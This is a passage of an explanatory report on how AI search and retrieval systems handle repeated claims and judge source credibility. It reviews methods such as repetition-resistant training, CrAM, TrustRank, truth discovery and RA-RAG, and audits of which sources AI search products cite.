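In their tests with misleading conversations, Xu and colleagues also varied how many AI agents gave a wrong answer before the model replied. As more agents did so, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on facts for which it knew little related information, and from 90% to 80% on facts for which it knew more. The model was markedly more accurate when one agent gave the right answer than when all of them were wrong. This is mildly encouraging for the patient, since one article may be enough to break the agreement among the forum threads.

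Having the model reconsider its answer in a second turn helped in nearly every test. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable, and for one Qwen2.5 model it increased the accuracy loss on less-supported facts from 25.7% to 31.6%.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect much further with extra training. They made two copies of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, and froze one as a "teacher". The teacher saw each pair of claims once. The other copy, the "student", also saw a version with one claim repeated, and learned to give the same probabilities as the teacher:

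loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In both terms, the teacher's input contains no repetition. The first term keeps the student's original source preferences, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a claim appears twice.

The student was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested on government agencies and social media users with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government claim conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a 79.2% reduction. Without repetition, the model's preference for the government claim fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original level.

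When government agencies were compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points before training to 7.2 after, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. Before training, repetition had about ten times as much influence as whether the source was a government agency or an anonymous account.

The repeated claims in this experiment were exact duplicates, and Schuster and colleagues point out that a system could have removed them before the model read anything. But on the web, people reword what they copy, and software that deletes similar pages may also delete independent confirmation. The training doesn't solve this either, because it teaches a model to give repetition less weight but not to work out whether two similar pages share an origin. A model that gives repetition too little weight might ignore six pharmacists who had each checked for themselves.

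### Giving the model a trust score

Developers can also give the model a judgement made elsewhere. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. They combined three ratings on a scale from 1 to 3:

credibility = min(relevance after a deduction for age, reliability of the source)

A document therefore needs to be relevant, recent and from a reliable source to get a high label. Adding the labels to the prompt did little for most models, so Pan and colleagues trained three models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents and explanations of how the labels led to the answer. One test used news questions with four options, in which three-quarters of the articles were fakes written by AI:

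| Model | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Same model, trained on similar data without labels | 32.9% | 38.3% |
| Same model, trained to use labels | – | 44.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Same model, trained to use labels | – | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% |

Several models scored below 25% with these articles, which is worse than random guessing. LLaMA-2 improved from 21.3% to 44.2% when trained with labels, but about three-quarters of that gain also appeared when it was trained without them, so learning to use the labels accounts for at most about a quarter. The labels made a larger difference on questions with outdated sources, where the model trained without them scored 58.9% and the model trained with them scored 82.6%.

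Errors in the labels often limited performance. On three sets of general questions, replacing automatic labels with correct ones raised the trained LLaMA-2 model's average score by 14.4 points. For untrained models, accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons when Pan and colleagues replaced the three levels with more detailed scores from 0 to 9.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, found a way to use scores without training the model. A language model uses "attention" to set how much each earlier token influences what it writes next, and it does this through many parallel parts called heads. CrAM multiplies the attention that some heads give to a document by the document's credibility score, then rescales the results to add up to one:

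new attention = rescale(old attention × credibility)

To choose the heads, Deng and colleagues used questions with one false document among several true ones. They made one head at a time ignore the false document and measured how much the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM changes only the heads with the largest effect. They tested it on trivia questions with Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, using either perfect scores or scores that GPT-3.5 assigned:

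| What the model read | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 55.7% (no scores used) | – |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 64.3% (no scores used) | – |
| The same four and one false document | 36.8% (no scores used) | – |
| All five, with scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Only documents with high enough scores | – | 57.7% |
| All five, with CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

When one of the five retrieved documents was false, the model was much less accurate than when it retrieved nothing. An AI had written the false document to support a wrong answer, so the document was probably more directly relevant to the question than the Wikipedia passages were, which fits what Wan and colleagues found. When Deng and colleagues added two more false documents supporting the same wrong answer, much like the patient's forum threads, CrAM again held up much better than the other methods.

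With perfect credibility scores, CrAM does no better than deleting the false document, which would leave the four Wikipedia passages and a score of 64.3%. When the credibility scores are imperfect, deletion can discard good documents, and CrAM beat it by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two sets of questions. CrAM also has a flaw that these tests could not reveal. It rescales the credibility scores so that the least credible document always gets zero and the most credible gets one. If a search returned three good journals with scores of 8, 9 and 10, the selected heads would give no attention to the journal that scored 8.

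A system can also account for the reliability of sources before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a reliability figure for its type of source. If a forum thread has a similarity of 0.85 and a reliability of 0.3, its score is about 0.26. The journal article, with a similarity of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.9, scores 0.72 and moves ahead. This could stop copied threads from pushing the article out of the results, but the test covered only cases where the type of source identified the unreliable documents.

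All these methods need scores. *CrEst* (2025) estimates them from how much the retrieved documents agree with each other, which avoids manual labelling. But copies agree almost perfectly, so a method like this could give high scores to six copied forum posts and a low score to the journal article, the only document that disagrees. Scores based on information outside the search results would avoid this problem, as long as their calculation doesn't also treat copies as independent evidence.

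## Whether trust ranking from web search carries over

Search engineers had to score how far a site can be trusted long before chatbot developers did. They have based these scores on links between pages, on lists of sites that people checked by hand, and on the accuracy of a site's claims. The scores don't depend on how far the search results agree with each other or on what the patient's model learned from forums. But each of the three methods rests on an assumption that may fail when a model writes the answer.

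### Links as endorsements

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, treats a link as an endorsement, and an endorsement from a high-scoring page counts for more. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page p as:

r(p) = α · sum of [r(q) / ω(q)] + (1 − α) / N

The sum covers every page q that links to p. Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is the damping factor, usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to, and every page also receives the same small fixed amount. Because the scores depend on each other, a program repeats the calculation until they barely change.

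Suppose the web has only five pages. S is a drug regulator's page and A is the journal's liver article, and they link to each other. X is a supplement shop, and F1 and F2 are forum threads. Each thread links to the shop, and the shop links to both threads. The fixed amount is 0.15 / 5 = 0.03, so:

S = 0.85 × A + 0.03 and A = 0.85 × S + 0.03, which gives 0.20 each

X = 0.85 × (F1 + F2) + 0.03 and F1 = F2 = 0.85 × X / 2 + 0.03, which gives X ≈ 0.29 and each thread ≈ 0.15

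The shop ranks first, although nobody outside its own circle links to it. Its owner could raise its score further by writing more threads. With ten instead of two, the shop would score about 0.40 and the journal 0.08.

### Trust that spreads from checked sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank to stop this kind of manipulation. It uses the same formula, but the fixed amount goes only to "seed" pages that a person has checked:

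t(p) = α · sum of [t(q) / ω(q)] + (1 − α) · d(p)

Here d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that good pages rarely link to bad ones. Trust weakens with each link away from a seed, and a page that links to many others passes little trust to each.

If the regulator's page is the only seed, its score is S = 0.85 × A + 0.15 and the journal's is A = 0.85 × S, which gives about 0.54 for the regulator and 0.46 for the journal. The shop and the threads score zero because no chain of links leads to them from the seed, however many threads the owner writes.

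Suppose the journal refuses retrieval but still lets search engines index its article. The article's score stays the same, but the model can't use its text. If the regulator's page doesn't mention the liver finding, the only usable pages that discuss the combination are the shop and the threads. A system that ranks by PageRank would put the shop first. One that uses TrustRank could reject them all, tell the patient that it can't read the most trusted page on her question, and send her there if it had the address.

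If the journal also blocks indexing, the search engine can no longer see the journal's link to the regulator. In the simple version of the formula, the regulator then loses most of its PageRank:

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | PageRank, A not indexed | TrustRank, A not indexed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (regulator) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| A (journal) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| X (shop) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
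| F1 and F2 (threads), each | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Under PageRank, a reliable site that blocks search crawlers can lower the scores of other reliable sites. TrustRank preserves the ranking in this case because the seed's trust doesn't depend entirely on incoming links.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. A program picked out sites from which many others could be reached through links. Gyöngyi then checked the top 1,250 and kept 178 as seeds. The researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, with 86 sites in the first and 665 in the second, and made groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. In a sample they checked by hand, almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank group were spam, meaning sites built to mislead search engines, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually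 none.

This is good evidence that TrustRank works against spam, but the test did not measure whether a site's claims were true, so it does not show how TrustRank would treat a forum where people sincerely repeat a false belief. Spammers can also gain trust by posting links on a respectable site's open message board. In a seven-page example from the paper, one mistaken link gives a bad page a score of 0.13, slightly more than the 0.12 of a good page. Another good page scores zero because nothing links to it. On the real web, more than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not tell which of them were good.

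### Reliability from checkable claims

Methods known as truth discovery ignore links and look at what sites claim. They assume that a reliable source makes mostly true claims, and that a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. This is circular, so a program starts with a guess about each source and improves it in rounds. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea to the web at Google. Their basic model gives the probability that a source with accuracy A states a particular value for a fact:

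P(source states v) = A if v is true, and (1 − A) / n if v is false

Here n is the number of possible wrong values. If sources make mistakes independently, each source adds a vote to the value it states, and the votes determine the value's probability:

vote = ln[n · A / (1 − A)]

P(v) ∝ exp(sum of the votes for v)

The program starts by giving every source the same accuracy, say 0.8. It uses these accuracies to calculate the probability of each claim, then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. It repeats these two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

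In an example from the paper, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each vote has a weight of about 2.7, and "American" gets a probability of 99.5%. With only one possible wrong answer, each vote would have a weight of about 0.4, and the probability would be only 69%. The formula assumes that sources are independent, and independent sources would rarely pick the same one of ten wrong answers, so their agreement counts as strong evidence. Copying breaks that assumption, and Dong and colleagues say that detecting copies among billions of pages remains unsolved.

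Scoring a site's reliability also depends on extracting its claims correctly. Dong and colleagues used 16 programs to extract facts as subject, attribute and value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The programs made far more errors than the sites did, so attributing every error to the site would have made the site's score much too low. The full model therefore estimates the reliability of each site and each program separately. If a reliable program extracts "USA" from a page and an unreliable one extracts "Kenya", the model treats "USA" as what the page probably says.

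Dong and colleagues extracted 2.8 billion such facts from more than 2 billion pages. The resulting accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank across 2,000 randomly chosen sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Forums often scored low too. For instance, one question-and-answer site said that the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

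For the patient's question, this is the most promising of the three approaches because it measures something close to what she needs. A journal could earn a high score from thousands of ordinary claims, which would be a reason to trust its new finding. But the method could score only about 5.6 million of 26 million sites because it extracted too few facts from the rest. Some scores also relied on trivial facts, which are weak evidence of reliability. Twelve of the 100 high-scoring sites had too many of these, including a Hindi film site that stated that its films were in Hindi.

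Dong and colleagues' method of labelling claims as true or false could also fail on new findings. They used Freebase, a public database of facts, and labelled a claim false if Freebase lacked it but listed a different value for the same attribute. This works well for birthplaces. But if a database listed nausea as the side effect of a drug combination and did not yet list liver damage, the same rule would label the journal's warning of liver damage false.

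Freebase also supplied better starting scores than the default of 0.8. Using them raised the full model's result from 0.44 to 0.69 on a measure of how well it separated true claims from false ones, where 1 is perfect. The comparison somewhat favors the Freebase scores, because the test labels also came mostly from Freebase. Still, it suggests that truth discovery, like TrustRank, works better when people have already checked part of the web.

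### Estimating reliability by voting

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery to language models in a system called RA-RAG. An ordinary retriever searches all documents together, so one source can fill the results. RA-RAG searches each source separately and has the model write one answer per source, or "I don't know" if the source doesn't cover the question. A second program discards answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, and another groups answers that mean the same thing. RA-RAG then picks an answer by a vote that gives reliable sources more weight.

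To find the weights, the system asks a set of test questions whose answers it doesn't know. All sources start with equal weight. After each round of voting, it calculates:

reliability w = questions where the source agreed with the vote / questions the source answered

weight v = N · w − 1

N is the number of sources. With nine sources, one that agrees with the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing.

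Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources. The reliable ones gave true information 90% of the time and the unreliable ones 10% of the time, and each source covered 60% of the questions. The researchers used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others to test the system. With Llama 3, the results on Natural Questions were:

| Unreliable sources | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
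|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The model scored 25.3% without any documents. RA-RAG did nearly as well as a system given each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were mostly false.

Much of this success comes from how the test's sources were built. For each question, a false source picked one of nine wrong answers at random. Two false sources therefore gave the same wrong answer only about one time in nine, while the reliable sources kept agreeing on the truth. If all seven unreliable sources had copied the same wrong answers, they would usually have won the first vote, and later rounds would have increased their weights. The patient's forum threads are much more like these copies than like the sources in the test.

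Selecting sources by relevance as well as reliability also improved accuracy in the experiments. With 1,000 sources, using only the four most reliable gave 68.9% accuracy with GPT-4o mini. Using the four most reliable among those with relevant information gave 76.8%, close to the 78.0% from using all 1,000, and required 99.1% less text. A developer could therefore keep a long list of specialist journals and consult only those that cover the question.

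Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real sources, checking statements by two politicians and posts from a breaking-news account against Google News results. The estimated reliabilities were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, and the true figures were 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. That is a good result, but these were widely reported claims, some of which professional fact-checkers had already judged. They say the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against. The liver finding has no other sources to check it against.

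### Spreading trust between documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came closer to TrustRank. Documents in a datastore often have no links between them, so their system connects documents that come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. A language model trained to compare statements finds the last two kinds of connection. In place of seeds, the system uses feedback from people on some of the documents. It then chooses a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for every document by making this total as small as possible:

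supporting pairs: w · (τᵢ − τⱼ)²

contradicting pairs: w · (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)²

documents with feedback: (τᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here w is the system's confidence in the connection, and y is close to 1 for documents that people marked reliable and close to 0 for those marked unreliable. Documents that support each other end up with similar scores. If two documents contradict each other, a high score for one lowers the other's score.

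Suppose the journal article contradicts one forum thread, and that thread supports a second one. If somebody marks the second thread as unreliable (y = 0), the total is smallest when both threads score 0 and the article scores 1. Marking it as reliable (y = 1) reverses all three scores, because the connections represent only which sources agree or disagree, and which side to believe depends entirely on the feedback.

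When a question arrives, the system ranks documents by a mix of trust and relevance:

ranking score = 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × relevance

Because the system adds weighted scores for trust and relevance, high trust can make up for low relevance. A trusted journal's article on a different subject, with a trust score of 0.9 and a relevance score of 0.2, gets 0.62. It ranks above a forum thread about the patient's two drugs, which has a trust score of 0.2 and a relevance score of 0.85 and gets 0.46. Li and Chen found that accuracy was stable when trust's weight was between 0.5 and 0.8, and fell slightly above that as trusted but less relevant documents entered the results.

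They tested the system on 300 questions from each of three standard sets. For half the questions, they added false documents that an AI had written to support a wrong answer. They gave the system feedback on 30% of the documents. Across three retrievers and three models, it beat the best competing method by 3 to 11 percentage points. A separate comparison on two of the question sets shows where the improvement came from:

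| What the system used | Correct answers | True documents among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 31% | 51% |
| Feedback, applied only to the rated documents | 36% | 62% |
| Feedback, spread through support and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| The same, plus connections between documents from one source | 49% | 92% |

Spreading the feedback helped more than the feedback itself, which is encouraging for anyone who can check only a small part of a collection. But the competing methods had no feedback, so part of the lead over them reflects extra information. The last row is also too favourable, because real sites mix true and false pages and the sources in this test did not. The two question sets don't record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented the sources and put true and false documents in separate ones. One mark against a document then counted, correctly, against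 everything else from its source.

Feedback would be harder to obtain in practice. Li and Chen simulated it by labelling documents they already knew to be true or false. The results improved even when 40% of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random, whereas the patient and people like her would all make the same error. Early liver damage often causes no symptoms, so someone who took both drugs and felt fine might approve of an answer that called the combination safe. Each approval would raise the forums' scores.

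Comparing every pair of documents also takes time. Building the connections took about 18 minutes for 1,037 documents. A million documents have over 900,000 times as many pairs, so the same method would need about 32 years on the same hardware. A larger system would have to compare only documents on similar subjects.

### Asking the model to judge authority

A model might already have learned much of what these methods calculate. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this on five open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The models rated the authority of 10,000 web domains that had public PageRank scores from 0 to 9. The best result came from Qwen3 with 32 billion weights when it saw only domain names, two at a time. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 means identical order.

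When two domains were at least five PageRank points apart, this model put them in the right order 98.7% of the time. When they were at most two points apart, it did so 35.6% of the time, perhaps because it often gave both the same rating. Adding text from the sites raised this to 75.1%. But in longer lists, adding text usually made the models' rankings worse, so it seems to help mainly when two domain names look equally respectable.

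These figures measure agreement with PageRank, which is a doubtful standard for trust. In the benchmark, social media sites have an average PageRank of 6.0, while government sites average 5.7. The models rated government sites about 8 or 9. One regional education department in China had a PageRank of 2, and Qwen3 gave it a 9. Yao and colleagues consider Qwen3's rating more accurate, since few sites link to a local authority. The models' ratings of social media were less sensible. Without page text, they were even higher than the sites' PageRank, probably because the names are famous.

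A smaller experiment tested whether such ratings lead to better answers. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can prevent heart disease and cancer. For each question, they picked ten pages from Bing, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. Before answering, a model scored the pages by relevance, usefulness or authority and kept the three with the highest scores. When scoring authority, it saw only the pages' web addresses.

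| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant | Most useful | Most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

Choosing sources by authority raised every model's accuracy by 13 to 17 points, while choosing them by relevance lowered it for four of the five models. This is the strongest evidence that judging sources by reputation still helps when a model writes the answer. Choosing by authority also requires no link data, seeds or feedback.

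The questions suited the method, though, because they were drawn from subjects where obscure sites often spread plausible errors and large institutions are usually right. They did not include cases where a little-known source is right and the well-known ones are wrong or lack the answer. The models also had to answer without their reasoning mode, and newer models might need less help.

A model's assessment of a source comes from its weights, so it may depend on the same training data that opt-outs have reduced. A model can recognise a government address from its ending alone, but it can recognise a small medical journal only if its training data mentioned the journal. If the journal opts out of training and few other sites discuss it, the model may have little information about the journal's reputation.

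### From a list of links to a written answer

PageRank and TrustRank were built for search engines that show a list of links and let the reader choose which to open. *Topical TrustRank*, a paper on search spam, notes that searchers usually look only at the first screen of results, typically ten. A patient could still see a journal's name in fourth place, below three forum threads, and click on it. When a model writes the answer, she sees its conclusion and perhaps a few citations. If the system passes only the top three passages to the model, the journal's passage can't affect the answer.

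But a model, unlike most searchers, can read all ten results and compare them, so its answer could be better than the result the reader would have chosen. That requires the model to give more weight to the journal because it reports patient data and the threads don't, but current models often give weight to repetition instead. The ranking therefore matters less when the model reads many results and evaluates them well than when it reads only a few.

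Cutting pages into passages can also separate a claim from the evidence against it. The liver article might begin by saying that doctors have long considered the combination safe, and then present evidence that it isn't. A retriever looking for passages about safety could return only the opening. Because the passage would carry the journal's high trust score, the system would present the old belief as trustworthy, even though the article argues against it. A search results page showing the same extract would at least have linked the patient to the full article. Developers can reduce this risk by having the model open the page after finding the passage, if the publisher allows it.

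A site's score is also an average over its claims, but an answer depends on one claim. If 1,000 sites cover a question and each is right 95% of the time, about 50 will get it wrong. A question worded like the wrong answer may bring back mostly those 50, all with scores of 95%. Scoring sites by subject would help, because a site that is careful about drugs may be careless about history. Dong and colleagues considered scoring sites separately for each kind of fact, but found that most sites offer too few facts. Their programs extracted only one fact each from more than a billion pages.

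Some sites have no single level of reliability. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of their test because each had too many different writers to be called good or bad as a whole. Much of what a chatbot finds on health forums and social media has this problem. A pharmacist and a supplement seller may post in the same thread, and the retriever may pass on either one's post under the forum's name.

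A seed list depends on the judgement of whoever chooses it. One researcher chose the 178 TrustRank seeds, and he kept only sites with an identifiable institution behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company. The rule was practical, since institutions are less likely to abandon their sites, but it excluded every independent expert. In a separate sample of 1,000 sites, the researchers could not assess 43, mostly East Asian sites with no English translation. A search engine that starts from such a list still shows other results further down, whereas a chatbot may present an answer from the favoured sites as the only one.

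Finally, people copy text without linking to it. A journal's finding may spread through newsletters, videos and chatbot answers that never link to the article, so its influence grows but its PageRank doesn't. Li and Chen's method connects documents by similar content instead of links. But copies always count as supporting each other, and the method gives documents with many supporting connections higher starting scores. If no feedback reaches a group of copies, they keep this advantage.

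### Established outlets and accurate small ones

The main objection to all these scores is that they favor established sources. Of the 85 sites that Dong and colleagues judged trustworthy, 65 had a PageRank of 0.5 or less. A chatbot that kept only high-PageRank sources would have excluded most of them. Yao and colleagues give a similar warning about respected academic blogs, which may offer more expertise on their subject than a news site with many more links.

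TrustRank can disadvantage a small journal even if a seed links to it, because the algorithm divides a seed's score among all its links. Suppose the seed is a medical library's directory of 5,000 journals. Each journal receives 0.85 / 5,000, or 0.017%, of the directory's score. If another seed with the same score has 50 links, one of them to a popular health forum, the forum receives 100 times as much. Dividing the score makes sense against spam, since people choose a few links more carefully than a few thousand. It works badly for a library, which may check every journal before adding it.

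The objection is weaker for common questions. If 20 hospitals and regulators explain correctly whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, a patient loses little when the system ignores an equally accurate blog, and she is protected from many inaccurate ones. Trust ranking does more harm with new findings, which often appear first in a single specialised source. The system would show the liver warning only after larger institutions repeated it, and in the meantime patients would take the two drugs together.

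Scores based on accuracy could correct some of this bias, because a small site can be as accurate as a large one. But they would help only small sites with enough checkable facts, so coverage would still be a problem. A developer could use TrustRank to remove obvious junk, apply accuracy scores where they exist, and choose among the remaining sources by relevance. No study here has tested this combination on real conflicts between sources.

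It would also help to separate sources with a bad record from sources with no record. TrustRank gives a score of zero to both a spam site and a good site that nobody links to. In one of their simpler methods, Gyöngyi and colleagues gave every unchecked page a score of one half to show that they knew nothing about it. A chatbot with too little information to score the journal could treat it the same way. It would then pass on the liver warning and add that no larger medical source has confirmed it yet.

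## Which sources AI search products cite in practice

AI companies reveal little about how their search products choose sources, but anyone can record which pages the products cite. Researchers have done this for hundreds of thousands of citations. These audits reflect the combined result of every step, from which publishers allow access to how the model words its answer. They show what users get, but rarely which step failed when an answer is wrong.

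### Ordinary web search as a baseline

The fairest comparison is with the search results people would otherwise have read. In *The Role of Search Engines*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) used connections in the UK, France and Germany to send four search engines about 1,300 queries on LGBTIQ+ issues between April and June 2024. About half the queries were neutral, such as "gay rights", and the rest were negative, such as "gay agenda". The researchers then looked up the credibility score of each site in the results. The scores came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100 and considers those below 60 untrustworthy.

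An average of 0.1 of Bing's first ten results came from sites scoring below 60, compared with 0.3 for Google, 1.9 for the Russian search engine Yandex and 2.9 for Mojeek, a small British one. Wording queries negatively raised the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation from 2% to 14% on Yandex and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. A chatbot's sources may therefore depend heavily on which search engine it uses.

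These figures cover one subject, and NewsGuard doesn't score many smaller sites or large platforms such as Facebook. Even so, Google and Bing set a high standard for AI products to match.

### What Google's AI Overviews cite

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google from the United States in March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%), but for 65% of those phrased as questions and 34 of the 35 that began with "can". A patient who typed "Can I take these two drugs together?" would probably see one.

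The researchers scored each site's credibility from 0 to 1 using a published measure that combines several expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The pages that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the same first page of results. Platforms where anyone can post, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 14.2% of the citations and 49.9% of the first-page links.

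But a first page had about 32 links on average, and few people look at them all. When Xu and colleagues compared the citations with only the highest links, the advantage disappeared:

| First-page links in the comparison | AI Overview citations | First-page links | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
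| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

Someone who usually clicks the first link would therefore get a slightly more credible source from ordinary search, but someone who browses the whole page would do better with the overview's citations. Most of these differences are small.

Nearly 30% of the sites that an overview cited did not appear on the first page of search results. These sites scored slightly higher than the other cited sites (0.757 against 0.724), and only 3.4% of the citations to them were to open platforms, compared with 18.5% of the other citations. Google's system seems to find good sources beyond the first page, which could help a small medical journal that ranks too low for most people to see.

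The credibility measure had no score for about 40% of the cited links and half of the first-page links. The unscored links could include both a supplement shop and a small journal. The researchers counted only 11 large sites as open platforms, so an independent health forum would not qualify.

### Which news sites chatbots cite

Other AI search products also mostly avoid unreliable news sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI systems and choose the better answer. The answers came from 12 models between March and May 2025. Among citations of news sites with a quality rating, high-quality sites made up 96.2% for OpenAI's models, 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's.

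OpenAI's models achieved this partly by drawing most of their news citations from a few outlets, which leaves few citations for small outlets, even accurate ones. Reuters supplied 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets together supplied 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, the quality of the news sites had no detectable effect on which answer users chose, though users tended to prefer longer answers. Training a model on such choices would teach it to write more but do little to make it cite better pages.

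News made up only 9% of all citations, about the same share as social media, so the figures on high quality apply to a small part of what the models used.

### Pages written by AI

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) examines whether AI products cite text written by other AI systems. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Most of the political and health questions came from users of AI Search Arena. One user had asked whether it was safe to take the anti-nausea drug Zofran with the laxative bisacodyl.

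The researchers could read the text of 19,154 cited pages, and a detection program classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8% of the pages it cited, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The program classified none of 200 human-written texts as AI-generated, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The true share is therefore probably higher than 16%.

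AI-written pages can still be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages' claims. Some of the pages were in an American government archive of medical papers. But AI-written pages can create false agreement between sources. If a model learned from forums that the patient's two drugs are safe together, a website could publish its answer as an article. Another chatbot might then retrieve the article and treat it as independent support for the forums.

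Google's AI Overviews may favour AI-written pages. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied queries on subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when both had the same search rank.

In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of AI search products, about 12% of the answers to health questions cited no sources. The models may have based those answers on their training instead of search results.

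### What gets a page cited

None of these audits compares cited and uncited pages by PageRank or any other link-based score. The closest evidence comes from a second test by Xu and colleagues, which used a reliability score calculated from links between news sites. By that score, AI Overview citations were no more reliable than the first-page links.

This result doesn't show that Google's AI ignores link authority, because the test covered only links that had both a link-based score and a score on the main credibility measure. On those links, the overviews' lead on the main measure was also only 0.005, compared with 0.110 in the full-page comparison. The lead therefore shrank mostly because the test covered fewer sites. Since the link-based score was designed for news sites, the test probably left out most open platforms. If so, AI Overviews do better mainly by citing fewer social media pages,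 and they are no better than ordinary search at choosing among news sites.

Links could also affect citations indirectly by raising a page's search rank. On average, 48% of the sites an overview cited were among the top ten results.

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, directly tested how position and other features affect citation. They work at Sprinklr, which sells marketing software, and wanted to know how businesses could get AI systems to cite their pages. They wrote pairs of product reviews that differed in one feature, such as whether the claims came with evidence, and replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones. They gave each pair to a model as its only search results and recorded which page it cited first. The experiment comprised 252,000 trials across six models and 18 features.

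They report the results as odds ratios. A value of 5 means that, for a typical pair, the model was five times as likely to cite the first kind of page first as the second kind. The table gives the results for two of the models:

| Difference between the pages | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic or off it | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Listed first or second | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
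| Dated 2026 or 2019 | Over 10,000 | 69 |
| Confident or hedged wording | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Claims with or without evidence | 2.1 | 46 |
| Consistent or self-contradictory | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Organised in sections or dense text | 1.3 | 0.8 |

When two pages were otherwise equivalent, the six models almost always cited the one listed first. Relevance, position and date had large effects on all six. Evidence, confident wording and consistency had smaller effects on most of them, and formatting had no consistent effect.

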